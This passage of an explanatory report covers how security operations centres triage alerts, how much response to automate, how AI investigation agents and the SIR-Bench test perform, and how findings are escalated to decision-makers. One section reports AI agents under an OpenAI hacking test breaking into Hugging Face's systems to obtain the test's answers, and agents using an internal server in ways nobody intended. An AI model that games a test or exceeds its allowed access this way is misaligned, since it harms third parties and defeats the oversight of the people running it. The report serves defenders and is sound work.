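# Human approval and automated response in security operations: who decides how a detected threat is resolved

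## What happens between a security alert and its resolution?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for attacks and responds to any it finds. Most of its work starts with an alert, a notice from a detection tool that some activity may be an attack. Someone then has to find out what happened, choose a response, and have the authority to carry it out. For a long time people did nearly all of this by hand. AI models now do much of the investigating, and some organisations let software lock accounts or cut machines off from the network without human approval. How much software should do without approval depends on details of the work that outsiders rarely see.

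Larger SOCs sort their analysts into tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which Tier 1 does the first sorting of alerts (triage), Tier 2 investigates, and Tier 3 hunts for hidden attackers and does forensic work. The analysts' main tool is a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers logs from across the organisation and raises an alert when the records match a rule. Other tools watch individual laptops and servers.

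An alert points to events that may amount to a security incident, and someone still has to decide whether they do. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, uses "event" for anything observable on a computer system, such as a login. It reserves "incident" for an occurrence that endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or security policy.

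### One alert, followed to the end

In a hypothetical case, someone signs in to a finance employee's account at 02:10 on a Saturday from a country where the account has never been used. They create a mailbox rule that forwards messages with "invoice" in the subject line to an address outside the company. A detection tool raises an alert, which joins the queue of the only analyst on the night shift.

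At triage, the analyst decides only whether to close the alert or look further. Forwarding rules are hard to triage because both thieves and ordinary employees create them. Microsoft's *Alert classification for suspicious inbox forwarding rules* starts with the destination. If it is another mailbox of the same person or an address that belongs to the company, the rule may be innocent. In our case, the analyst can't identify the address's owner, so she opens an investigation.

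Next, she compares the sign-in with the employee's past activity. Microsoft supplies queries that search the previous 30 days for the same internet provider, country and browser. Another query finds colleagues whose mail has started going to the same outside address. She also looks for failed sign-ins shortly before the rule appeared. Suppose she finds eleven on Friday evening, and a provider that the employee has never used. She concludes that the activity is malicious.

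How to respond is a separate choice. She could end the session and switch off the rule, which would barely inconvenience the employee. She could disable the whole account, but if the employee is due to release supplier payments at eight that morning, that would stop the payments as well as the intruder. She could also leave the intruder alone for an hour to learn what he wants. Nelson and colleagues accept that teams sometimes do this, but they want the legal department consulted first and warn that the intruder may use the time to reach other systems.

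Containment means stopping the attack from spreading. For a hijacked mailbox, Microsoft's *Responding to a compromised email account* recommends disabling the account and revoking its sessions, since an attacker who is already signed in may otherwise stay signed in. Removing the attacker takes longer. The analyst has to delete the forwarding rule and look for other ways the attacker set up to get back in, such as a phone registered to approve sign-ins, an application allowed to read the mailbox, or an administrative role given to the account. The team decides how far to search, since the attacker can still have a way in after the password is changed.

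Repair deals with the weakness that let the attacker in. If the employee typed her password into a fake login page, the company might switch off automatic forwarding to outside addresses for everyone. That affects hundreds of other people, so the owner of the mail system will want a say. Recovery comes last and means resetting the password, re-enabling the account and checking that the employee can work. Nelson and colleagues advise confirming the recovery with the system owner and declaring the incident over by criteria that the organisation wrote down beforehand. Remediation is the usual word for everything from containment to repair.

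In practice, teams often contain a suspected threat before they have confirmed it. Microsoft, for example, prefers that a suspect account stay disabled until the investigation is complete, so the team may learn later that the account was never stolen.

The same case can end much sooner if the analyst rings the employee and learns that she is abroad on holiday, forwarding invoices to her own accountant with her manager's permission. The analyst then closes the alert, which is by far the most common kind of resolution. It commits the company to doing nothing, and usually nobody looks at the alert again. Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks* classify such cases as "benign true positive", meaning that the tool correctly detected something suspicious but the activity was authorised.

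A global study cited in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) found that SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. If an ignored alert is a real threat, the attacker can continue, just as if an analyst had closed the alert by mistake.

Microsoft has described a real attack in which a customer did not act on two alerts. An employee signed in through a phishing page that relayed the login, including the second authentication step, to the genuine page and kept a copy of the session cookie. Microsoft's software raised a high-severity alert about the unfamiliar sign-in, but the customer did not act on it. A month later somebody, probably a criminal who had bought the cookie, used it to sign in, and the customer did not act on that alert either. The intruder read the mail, registered lookalike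 domains, made an inbox rule to hide replies and sent out new instructions for a wire transfer. Microsoft's software, now combining several signals, then disabled the account automatically, and nobody acted on the wire instructions. Microsoft is advertising its own product here, so the outcome is not evidence of how often the product succeeds. The case is more useful as an example of how alerts can go unanswered.

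### Verdict, response and authority

"The system resolved the alert" can mean that software judged the activity, that it chose the remedy, or that it had permission to apply the remedy without human approval. People often don't distinguish these meanings, which causes a good deal of confusion about automation.

The verdict is a question of fact, in this case whether the employee or somebody else created that rule. Two competent analysts with the same logs should usually agree on it. Choosing a response requires knowledge that the logs may not contain, such as the payments due at eight, so an analyst who correctly concludes that the account is stolen may still be wrong to disable it. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds of context that analysts weigh when they decide "whether and how to act on an alert", including which assets the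 business most needs to protect and what legal obligations it has.

The organisation decides who may act on a threat, however strong the evidence is. Nelson and colleagues expect a company's incident policy to name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment, and they note that senior leadership may reserve decisions such as shutting down a critical service. A night analyst who is certain that the payment system should be stopped may therefore still lack the authority to stop it.

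A playbook is a response procedure, written before any alert arrives, that fixes some of these choices. Palo Alto Networks' *Exchange forwarding rule configured* covers almost the same situation as the Saturday alert. The software judges the alert by counting suspicious signs, including an unusual location and a user whose account already carries a high risk score. With two signs, it signs the user out and disables the forwarding rule. With more than two, it goes on to remove the rule, but it takes the harshest step, disabling the account, only "upon analyst decision". A customer could change how the software judges the alert, which response follows each count, or which steps need an analyst's decision, without changing the other two.

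### In the loop, on the loop, or out of it

Suppose software flags the Saturday account as compromised and proposes disabling it. With a *human in the loop*, the software prepares the action and waits for a person to approve it. If the analyst is busy until three o'clock, the invoices keep going out until then.

With a *human on the loop*, the software disables the account at 02:11, within limits the company set in advance, and a person watching can stop or reverse the action. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, would use this arrangement only for reversible actions with bounded consequences, and would have people check a sample of them afterwards. Under *full automation*, the software acts and people find out later or not at all. Ghanem places all three arrangements on a longer scale of autonomy levels, and thinks that most disputes about "human oversight" are really about whether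 the speaker means in the loop or on it.

The automatic feature that disabled the account in Microsoft's fraud case is an example of a human on the loop. It can contain machines and suspend accounts during an attack without waiting for approval, and the customer's security team can undo every action. But if nobody checks the console from Saturday night until Monday, the response is fully automated during that time.

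One company can use all of these at once, and even a single playbook can mix them. Palo Alto Networks' procedure, for example, signs the user out automatically but waits for an analyst before disabling the account. So it makes little sense to call a SOC "automated" without specifying the action.

### Rare attacks and wrong verdicts

A false positive is a verdict that harmless activity is malicious, as when the employee on holiday loses her account. A false negative is a verdict that an attack is harmless, as when the analyst closes the alert and the thief goes on reading invoices. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate incidents, treats the missed attack as the worse mistake because the attacker keeps his access, while a false alarm only wastes an analyst's time. That is fair when the verdict goes to an analyst. But when the verdict automatically triggers a lockout, a false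 positive locks the employee out of her account and may make the company miss its payment run.

SOC staff also use "false positive" more loosely, for any alert that turns out not to matter. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners for *99% False Positives* and found that most such alerts were correct reports of behaviour that had a legitimate explanation. The holiday forwarding rule would be one of them. Better detection would not necessarily remove these alerts, because the tool detected the behaviour correctly but had no information about the manager's permission.

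All this is hard because of the base rate, the share of alerts that are real attacks. Yang, Chen and colleagues measured it in a working SOC in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*. According to the summary in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), that SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, 27% to failed attempts and 49% to activity with a business reason. Other SOCs may have different rates.

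If 10 of 100,000 alerts are real attacks, a triage system that recognises 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless alerts will flag about 10 real attacks and about 1,000 harmless alerts. Roughly 99% of the alerts it flags are therefore false, even though it classifies 99% of all alerts correctly. For half of the flagged alerts to be real, it could misjudge only one harmless alert in 10,000. Axelsson (1999) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

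The same low rate of attacks makes closing alerts look accurate. Closing all 100,000 without reading them would be correct 99.99% of the time but would miss every attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) therefore reports both the share of dismissed alerts that were benign and the false-negative rate, which is the share of attack alerts that the system wrongly dismissed. If a vendor quotes only the first figure, the buyer learns little about how many attacks the system misses.

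In a user study for *SherAgent* (2026), analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate a single high-severity alert. At that pace, a thousand flagged alerts would take about 20 to 40 people a full eight-hour shift. It is unclear how many SOCs face such a load. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest near 1,000, far below the count in Yang's SOC, and notes that no standard benchmark exists. I suspect some counts include alerts that other organisations filter out first.

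### From checklists to agents

In early SOCs, according to Mohsin and colleagues, SIEM rules raised the alerts and people did everything afterwards. This was slow, but the workload was light enough to allow it. Nelson and colleagues write that in 2012, when NIST published the previous edition of its incident guide, incidents were relatively rare and teams usually finished with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

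Analysts in those SOCs already followed written checklists, and the next step was to turn the checklists into programs. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software connects to the firewall, the mail system, the account directory and the ticketing system, and runs programs called playbooks across them. A playbook might block a sender whose address is on a blocklist, or isolate a machine that shows signs of malware. The Palo Alto Networks procedure is a SOAR playbook. Its fixed steps make it fast and predictable, but they don't account for anything its author did not foresee. If the employee told her manager on Thursday that she was flying abroad, a playbook will consider that only if somebody wrote a step to check. *Toward Robust Security Orchestration and Automated Response in Security Operations Centers* (2025) adds that the drag-and-drop tools used to build many playbooks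 handle complicated logic poorly, and that large playbooks become hard to manage.

That paper's remedy is to have a large language model write the workflow for each incident. Such an LLM agent runs a query, reads the result, and decides what to look at next, much as the night analyst did. It might check the employee's calendar for the trip without being told to. How well agents investigate has to be tested, but using them also changes how managers authorize actions. A manager can read a whole playbook before allowing it to disable accounts, but an agent has no finished list of steps to review, so the manager must instead decide which actions it may take, on which accounts, and when it must stop and ask.

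## How does an AI model investigate an alert, and how good is its report?

An LLM agent reads and writes text, so it can't look at a company's computers directly. When a detection tool raises an alert, ordinary software passes the alert to the model with instructions and a list of tools, such as a log search or the staff directory. The model writes a request, for example a query for one employee's sign-ins over the past 30 days. The software runs the query and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model has enough information to write a report or reaches a limit on time or cost.

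### The investigation loop

For the Saturday alert, with its 02:10 sign-in and new forwarding rule, an agent would begin by reading the alert and listing explanations that fit. A thief may have the password, the employee may be travelling, or a contractor may be testing the mail system. Each would leave different records. If the employee is travelling, her calendar should show a trip and her phone has probably connected from the same country as the sign-in. A thief would more likely leave failed sign-ins, and no other record would place her abroad.

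The agent therefore queries for records that would distinguish between the explanations, and drops any explanation that the results contradict. Sometimes a result suggests a new explanation. For example, if a colleague's mail is also going to that outside address, the company may be facing a campaign against several accounts, and the agent should widen its search.

The report then gives a verdict, a level of confidence, the evidence and a proposed action. For the Saturday case, the verdict might be malicious with high confidence, and the proposed action might be to end the session and switch off the rule. A person reads the report and decides what to do, or in some companies software carries out the proposed action.

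Empty results are a common source of error in this loop. If a search for last month's sign-ins returns nothing, there may have been none, but the log may also go back only two weeks, or the agent may have misspelled the account name. People misread empty results too, though an analyst who has worked at a company for years usually knows which of its logs are unreliable. An agent can also settle too early on one explanation, such as theft, and then run only the queries that could confirm it.

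### Anthropic's CLUE

Anthropic (2026) describes CLUE (Claude Looks Up Evidence), a system that its own security team built. Its triage component, CLUE Triage, handles every alert before an analyst does. It collects context from chat messages, internal documents, code and business data, then labels the alert a false positive, a true positive, malicious or expected behaviour, with a confidence score. If engineers discussed planned maintenance in a chat channel that morning, CLUE can find the conversation. The detection tool lacked this kind of information in the holiday version of the Saturday case, where the manager had approved the forwarding.

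For a longer investigation, an analyst types a question in plain English. One instance of the model, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns parts of it to sub-agents, which run database queries in parallel. The orchestrator then combines their findings into a summary. An average session involves 25 tool calls and nearly 11 queries, and takes three to four minutes. In one demonstration, the team asked whether, in the past two months, three contractors had opened documents they shouldn't have. Jackie Bow, the team's technical lead, estimates that this would take half a day or more by hand. CLUE finished in minutes and provided recommendations and a record of every query.

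Anthropic's team argued early on about how much of the investigation to prescribe, and decided to limit which tools and data the model could use but leave the strategy open. According to Anthropic, the model often took paths that the team would not have written into a playbook, and some of them turned up context that people would have missed. The drawback is that the model may investigate the same alert differently on different days. Anthropic considers this an advantage because a second investigation may find what the first one missed, and the team is experimenting with running several strategies at once and comparing them. The variation does seem useful if someone compares the results. But if two investigations of the same alert would reach opposite verdicts, at least one is wrong, and a team that runs only one won't see the disagreement.

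Over 30 days, CLUE made about 27,000 tool calls, which Anthropic estimates would have taken people 1,870 hours. At 25 calls a session, that is roughly 1,080 investigations, each replacing about 1.75 hours of manual work. Anthropic itself claims a smaller saving, describing CLUE as five to ten times faster than manual triage. The difference may be the time people still spend reading the results.

Before CLUE Triage, roughly one alert in three was a false positive, and the rate is now 7%. This figure describes the alerts that take up analysts' time. It does not measure how many real attacks CLUE dismissed, so it does not mean that CLUE is 93% accurate. CLUE also has a separate label for expected behaviour, so the 7% may exclude authorised activity that many practitioners would call a false positive.

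Anthropic writes that accuracy is "harder to quantify than speed". Analysts review CLUE's labels and record where they disagree, but the team is still working out how to measure how often Claude catches something analysts would have missed, or the reverse. Anthropic published these figures to promote a product, so this admission is more believable than its other claims.

The best argument for CLUE may be its coverage. Nobody at Anthropic had time to examine the weaker signals before CLUE, which now processes thousands of them in batches. For these signals, even a mediocre investigator would be better than none, provided that people don't treat its "false positive" label as proof that nothing happened.

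### Agents at other companies

The design-software company Figma built agents that read the whole chat thread about an alert, check audit logs and query more than 100 other sources. InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* reports that Figma's engineers now resolve complex alerts about 70% faster. The agents can prepare code fixes, which stay in draft by default. Calls to on-call staff fell by 20% because the agents lowered the severity of some alerts. Lowering the severity is a decision about the response, since a low-severity alert that arrives overnight usually waits until people get to work.

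Figma's engineers found that memory contributed most to the system's usefulness over time. The agents store past alerts, guidance on how to behave and notes on how the databases are organised. Memory can also preserve errors. If an analyst once accepted a thief's forwarding address as harmless, an agent that retrieves that case may repeat the mistake.

Other companies divide the work between cheap and expensive methods. At Elastic, a maker of search and security software, fixed queries close the obvious false positives and specialised agents investigate the rest. Elastic says a 30-minute investigation now takes less than three minutes. In Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents*, findings pass through progressively more advanced models. Both designs save money, but the later stages depend on what the earlier ones pass on, so a mistake in an early filter can be hard to recover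 from.

These companies mostly report time saved, which is easy to count. Checking whether an agent's verdicts are right requires testing it on cases whose answers are already known.

### SIR-Bench: a test with known answers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, built the *SIR-Bench* test to detect what it calls "alert parroting", where an agent restates the alert in new words and presents the result as an investigation. Many earlier tests asked models questions about forensics or had them search for a planted answer.

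The team started with 129 incident patterns from its own security response records, with customer details removed. It recreated each one in a controlled cloud environment and ran the attack there, so the logs came from real activity. A language model then produced variations with different names, regions and techniques. Security engineers reviewed every variation and rejected about 15% because they were unrealistic or had too little evidence. This left 794 cases, including 475 attacks and 319 cases of harmless activity that looked suspicious, such as unusual but legitimate work by an administrator.

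Five engineers with three to eight years of experience wrote the answers. One labelled each case and another checked it. The two agreed on the verdict 94.2% of the time, but their lists of the new findings an investigation should produce overlapped by only 81.3% on average.

Amazon ran its own agent ten times. On average it recognised 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14 of 475, and correctly rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. For attacks, *SIR-Bench* also measured what share of the expected new findings appeared in the agent's report. A finding counted as new only if it was absent from the alert and the agent had to query a tool to discover it. The agent reported 41.9% of them, or 5.67 per case. The results varied a good deal by type of case:

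| Type of case | Attacks recognised | False alarms rejected | Expected new findings reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing (brute force) | 99.3% | 61.0% | 35.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 97.3% | 76.8% | 41.9% |
| Misconfiguration | 94.0% | 82.7% | 25.2% |
| Malicious file execution | 96.3% | 47.8% | 18.0% |

Two of the overall figures don't match these rows. Amazon reports 73.4% for rejected false alarms, but weighting the rows by number of cases gives about 68.6%. It reports 41.9% for new findings, which can't be the average because it equals the highest row and the other three are lower. The weighted average is about 34%. The 97.1% for attacks matches the rows. The agent therefore seems good at recognising attacks, weaker than Amazon reports at clearing harmless activity, and likely to leave out more than half of what an expert would want to know about an attack.

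Malicious files were hard for the agent because it could read only CloudTrail, the log of commands that users and programs send to AWS. CloudTrail records that someone started a server, but not which programs then ran on it or which files changed, so no model could have found that evidence. The agent still called 96.3% of these attacks malicious, but it also called 38 of the 73 harmless cases malicious. It apparently leaned towards suspicion when it had little evidence.

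Amazon compares its agent with Tier 2 analysts, who it says typically recognise 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. The comparison is weak because no analyst worked through the 794 cases. The human figures come from general SOC records, and people in a SOC work under time pressure on whatever arrives. If the recalculated 68.6% is right, the agent rejects a slightly smaller share of false alarms than the analysts do. Amazon also built the test, the agent and the cloud service in which both ran, so the result may not carry over to an agent working with another company's logs.

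About 60% of the benchmark's cases were attacks, far more than in a working SOC. If only 10 of 100,000 alerts were real attacks, an agent that rejects 73.4% of false alarms would flag about 26,600 harmless ones. The true number would probably be lower, because Amazon designed its harmless cases to look suspicious and most everyday alerts are easier. The benchmark's error rates are therefore unlikely to hold in a live queue.

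The benchmark credits a finding when enough of its words appear, in the same order, in a sentence of the agent's report. This method matched human markers' judgments 91.3% of the time, but it could credit a sentence that contradicts the finding, because "the key was used from outside" and "the key was not used from outside" share nearly all their words. Amazon doesn't report how many of the agent's other statements were false. A report could contain most of the expected findings along with several invented ones and still score well.

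### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to use AI to investigate a real attack by a group of AI agents soon after it happened. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also credits AI with detecting the break-in. Language models were sorting the company's security signals, and a correlation between several of them revealed the attack.

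Hugging Face later published a longer, less flattering account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026). According to the summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools had produced signals, but the alerts didn't rise in priority as they should have, and the signals weren't connected while the attack was under way. The two accounts are compatible if the AI triage found the intrusion late. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that each of the early probes fell below the threshold for escalation. A human or machine investigator who judges alerts one at a time could therefore have a defensible reason to close every one.

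The intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the security team cut the intruder's network access on Monday 13 July. The company has since changed its alerting to page a responder within minutes of a serious signal, on any day of the week. Even with better analysis, this change would have been needed, because a correct finding on a Saturday is of little use if nobody sees it before Monday.

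Responders used agents to analyze the intruder's activity log, which held more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Some of the evidence was encoded, and noze reports that a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the team eventually found. Relying on that search alone would have left the rest off the list of credentials to replace.

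The agents worked quickly, but when the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still could not say whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. According to noze's reading of the 27 July report, the intruder had not reached that data.

Hugging Face's team first tried hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the large amounts of real attack code that the investigation required because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Running it on Hugging Face's own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before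 they need it, but says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

#### Who decided what

According to the accounts, AI detected and analyzed the intrusion. People chose to switch models, and noze writes that the security team cut network access. Hugging Face also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It writes only that "we" replaced credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines, and took the other remaining steps. It does not say who ordered each step or describe an agent acting on its own findings.

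OpenAI (2026) wrote in a statement of 21 July that Hugging Face's "security team and agents" had detected and stopped the activity. This could mean that agents took part in the containment, but the statement gives no details. So the case is good evidence that AI can speed up the analysis of a large intrusion, but we can't learn much from it about letting AI order the response.

#### Who the intruder was

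In the same statement, OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was a combination of its own models. The company had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model it ran on.

Hugging Face's investigators could not have worked this out only from what the intruder did on their systems. OpenAI's later technical report explains how the two companies made the connection. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity on their own network. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across OpenAI's server name in its own investigation.

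### What a reader needs in order to check a report

Someone who receives an agent's report has to decide whether to trust it, often within minutes. Anthropic keeps a transcript of every CLUE investigation, which helps by showing an analyst what the model examined and how it reached its conclusion. But nobody can read 25 tool calls for each of several dozen alerts a day, so the report should link each important claim to the record that supports it.

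The answer key for *SIR-Bench* is a reasonable template for an AI model's report. It lists the log entries, affected resources and times for every expected finding. With these details, an analyst can open a log entry and check whether it supports a statement in the report. The report should also include the query, since a search can return a correct record but miss other relevant ones.

Some claims have to be inferred because no single record supports them. The engineers who labelled the Amazon cases added findings of this kind, including one that an attacker had "established persistence", meaning created a way to get back in later. The log shows that someone created a user and then generated an access key for it. An administrator setting up a new colleague's account would leave the same two entries. If a report gives only the conclusion, the reader can't see that there is another explanation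 to rule out.

For the Saturday alert, a report that kept these things apart might contain the following:

| Statement | Status | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone created a forwarding rule after the 02:10 sign-in | Recorded | The entry in the mail system's audit log |
| Eleven sign-ins failed on Friday evening | Recorded | The query and the eleven entries |
| The employee did not make the 02:10 sign-in | Inferred | The unfamiliar provider and country; a holiday would also explain them |
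| Whether the intruder read the supplier contracts | Unknown | Nothing, because the company doesn't log which messages a user opens |

The last row is the easiest to leave out of a report. Here, "We found no evidence that the intruder read the contracts" would be true whether or not the intruder read them, though it sounds reassuring. A report should state which logs the agent searched, what period they cover and what they can't record. In the malicious-file cases in Amazon's test, a reader who knew that the agent had seen only CloudTrail would have had good reason to check the server before believing the verdict.

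Raw evidence can mislead too. SANS says the log at Hugging Face was full of the intruding agents' monologues and of test code that resembled malicious software. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists invented log material among the signs of an AI-driven attack. An agent summarising such a log might report that the intruder installed a hidden program, when the log contains only text about one. The report should say only that the text appears in the log until the installation is confirmed from the affected machine. SANS thinks it is often better to rebuild machines from clean copies than to reconstruct an intruder's route that may be partly imaginary.

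A confidence score is harder to check than any of this. A score of 90% is informative if about nine in ten verdicts with that score prove correct. A team can find this out only by following up a sample of those verdicts, including some on alerts that the agent closed. Anthropic's account of CLUE doesn't include such a comparison. Until a team has made one, it can use the scores to decide which alerts to read first, but it has little basis for relying on them instead of reading the alerts.

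A report should also state separately what caused an activity and whether anyone authorised it. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face began, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders correctly traced it to a cybersecurity test in which AI agents were using an internal server in ways nobody had intended. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Whatever their reasons, a label like "expected behaviour" would have been wrong about the agents' use of the server, even though the test itself was expected.

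OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if its monitoring pages them and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the warning is a false positive. It is also writing down who has the right to pause or end a test, isolate systems and approve their return to service.

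## Who receives the report, and who may order a response?

By half past two on the Saturday in the example, the night analyst has good evidence that a thief is using the finance employee's account. She may be allowed to end the session herself. Disabling the account would delay the supplier payments due at eight, so she needs approval from someone in finance, who is asleep and probably doesn't know what a forwarding rule is.

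According to Nelson and colleagues, incident handlers used to respond to attacks almost on their own, but most organisations now depend on many other people too. Their guide suggests naming one person to lead each incident, whom many companies call the incident commander. The commander decides what to do first, assigns tasks and works out whom else to call. The analyst may also do this on a quiet night, but once several people are involved, someone has to stop reading logs and coordinate the others.

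The table shows a typical route for the Saturday report. Most of the roles come from Nelson and colleagues. Their guide doesn't specify times, so those in the table are illustrative.

| Reader | What they decide | What they need to read | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Whether the activity is malicious, and any action within her own authority | Log entries, the queries behind them, what nobody has checked yet | Minutes |
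| Incident commander | Priorities, who does what, whom to wake | A summary, open tasks with expected finishing times, next steps | Within 15 minutes of the verdict |
| System owner | How much disruption the business can bear, and for how long | What will stop working, and when | Before anyone disables the account |
| Lawyers | Whether the company must notify anyone | What data was exposed, and when the company learned of it | Saturday morning |
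| Communications staff | What to tell employees, customers and the press | Facts the team has confirmed | Before anyone outside asks |
| Executives | Whether to stop a critical service or make a public disclosure | The effect on the business and the available choices | Saturday morning, or at once if a critical service is at risk |
| Board | Whether management is handling the risk well | A short account, with any pattern across incidents | The next meeting, unless the damage is serious |

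An incident can affect systems with different owners. For example, one team may run the mail system while the finance manager runs payments. If the analyst asks only the mail team, they will tell her that disabling one mailbox is harmless, even if payments depend on it.

Who receives the report also depends on who is suspected. If the employee made the rule herself to steal invoices, human resources has to know, and calling her to ask about the rule would warn her. Contacting the police isn't the analyst's job either. Nelson and colleagues want designated people to contact law enforcement and regulators, with management's approval.

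### The Saturday finding, written for three readers

The analyst needs enough detail to check the verdict and act on it:

> This activity is assessed as malicious with high confidence. The sign-in at 02:10 came from a provider and country that this account has not used in the past 30 days, after eleven failed attempts on Friday evening. The session then created a rule that forwards mail with "invoice" in the subject to an outside address. The session is still open. Travel would also explain the location, and nobody has reached the employee. Nobody has yet checked for newly registered phones, connected applications, or other mailboxes forwarding to the same address. You may revoke the sessions and switch off the rule now, but disabling the account needs approval from finance.

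The finance manager gets a phone call, followed by a text message:

> Someone has probably broken into the mailbox of the colleague who releases your supplier payments. We have signed the intruder out, but they may be able to get back in, so we want to disable the account until Monday. Your colleague could not then release the payments at 08:00. Can somebody else release them, or can the payments wait? Please call the security desk by 03:05. If we have not heard from you or your deputy by then, we will disable the account.

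The chief financial officer reads this at seven:

> An intruder probably had access to one finance employee's mailbox for at least 25 minutes last night. We have disabled the account. The deputy finance manager will release this morning's supplier payments on time. The intruder may have read supplier contracts and could use them to send us false payment instructions. We can't tell from our logs which messages the intruder opened. Until further notice, staff will phone suppliers to confirm any change of bank details. Our lawyers are checking whether we have to notify anyone. You don't need to decide anything now. We will send the next update at noon.

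The second message leaves out the failed sign-ins because they wouldn't help the finance manager decide about the payments. It asks one question, sets a deadline and explains what will happen if nobody replies. It goes by phone because the thief may still be reading the company's mail.

All of these messages keep the uncertainty. People tend to drop the word "probably" as they summarise each other's summaries, and by Monday the board may hear that a criminal stole the supplier contracts, or that nothing was taken. A language model could draft all the versions from the same investigation in seconds. It should work from the evidence each time, since a summary of the finance manager's message would omit the contracts.

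### How a severity rating sets the route

Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive, because there are never enough people. They call the evaluation of an incident's risk, and the priority that follows from it, perhaps the most critical decision points in the whole response. Their guide lists six examples of factors to weigh. For the Saturday case, the ratings might look like this:

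| Factor | Saturday case |
|---|---|
| Importance of the asset | High, because the employee can release payments |
| Effect on operations | None so far |
| Effect on data | Unknown; invoices and supplier contracts were in the mailbox |
| Stage of the attack | The intruder is inside and is already collecting mail |
| Type of attacker | Probably a fraudster |
| Ease of recovery | Easy for the account, hard for money sent to the wrong bank |

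The guide leaves each organisation to turn such factors into a scale. One published scale is the US government's Cyber Incident Severity Schema of 2016, which runs from level 0 (baseline) to level 5 (emergency). An incident reaches level 3 if it is likely to have a demonstrable effect on matters such as public safety, national security or the economy. The government treats incidents at level 3 and above as significant. The Saturday case would be unlikely to rise above level 1, even if the company lost a month of supplier payments.

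The US scale helps a government decide when to get involved. A company needs to know whom to wake, so it has to define its levels by its own possible losses. Suppose it has four levels, with level 1 the most severe. Level 4 incidents can wait for office hours, and level 3 incidents go to whoever is on shift. Level 2 incidents require paging the incident commander and the system owner, and level 1 incidents require waking an executive as well. The Saturday case is probably level 2, but it would become level 1 if the analyst found that the chief executive's mail was going to the same address.

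Rating an incident too low can therefore do as much harm as reaching the wrong verdict. If an AI agent correctly judged the account stolen but rated the case level 4, the report would reach finance on Monday, two days after the payment run. A team that checks only the agent's verdicts would count this case as a success. The team should also review a sample of low ratings, particularly if agents can lower ratings, as Figma's can.

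People in SOCs say "escalate" for almost any call for help. In Nelson and colleagues' guide, escalation generally means getting more resources or time, and elevation means involving higher management. An analyst who can't search 400 mailboxes alone needs escalation, such as two more analysts to share the work. But more analysts can't settle whether the company should risk late payments or a possible theft, so that decision has to go to higher management.

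### On-call rotas, and what happens when nobody answers

An on-call rota lists who must answer at a given hour, usually with a backup. Paging software calls the first person and, if they don't reply before the escalation deadline, calls the next. Suppose the analyst asks for approval at 02:35, and the software allows ten minutes each for the finance manager, the deputy and the finance director. If none of them answers, she has nobody left on the rota to ask at 03:05.

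The company should already have a written rule for what happens if nobody answers the request. Without one, the request expires and the account stays enabled, which may give the thief a way back in even though nobody decided to allow it. Microsoft's fraud case, in which a customer acted on neither of two alerts, shows the harm that can result from inaction.

A company can instead treat an unanswered request as approval, pass the decision to the analyst, or keep calling people. For one employee's mailbox, treating no answer as approval seems right, because somebody can switch the account back on in minutes and suppliers can usually cope with a payment that is a few hours late. For the whole payment system, most companies would want the software to keep calling executives until one answers.

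Rotas also fail for ordinary reasons. Many paging tools stop ringing once the recipient presses a button to acknowledge the call. A finance manager may press it and fall asleep again without deciding anything, so the deadline should run until someone makes a decision. Phone numbers change, and people swap shifts without updating the rota. Nelson and colleagues recommend exercising procedures periodically, which for a rota can be as simple as phoning whoever is on call at three in the morning once a quarter. An escalation deadline helps only if a serious signal pages someone, which is why Hugging Face changed its alerting after the July intrusion.

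### How OpenAI routes alerts about its own agents

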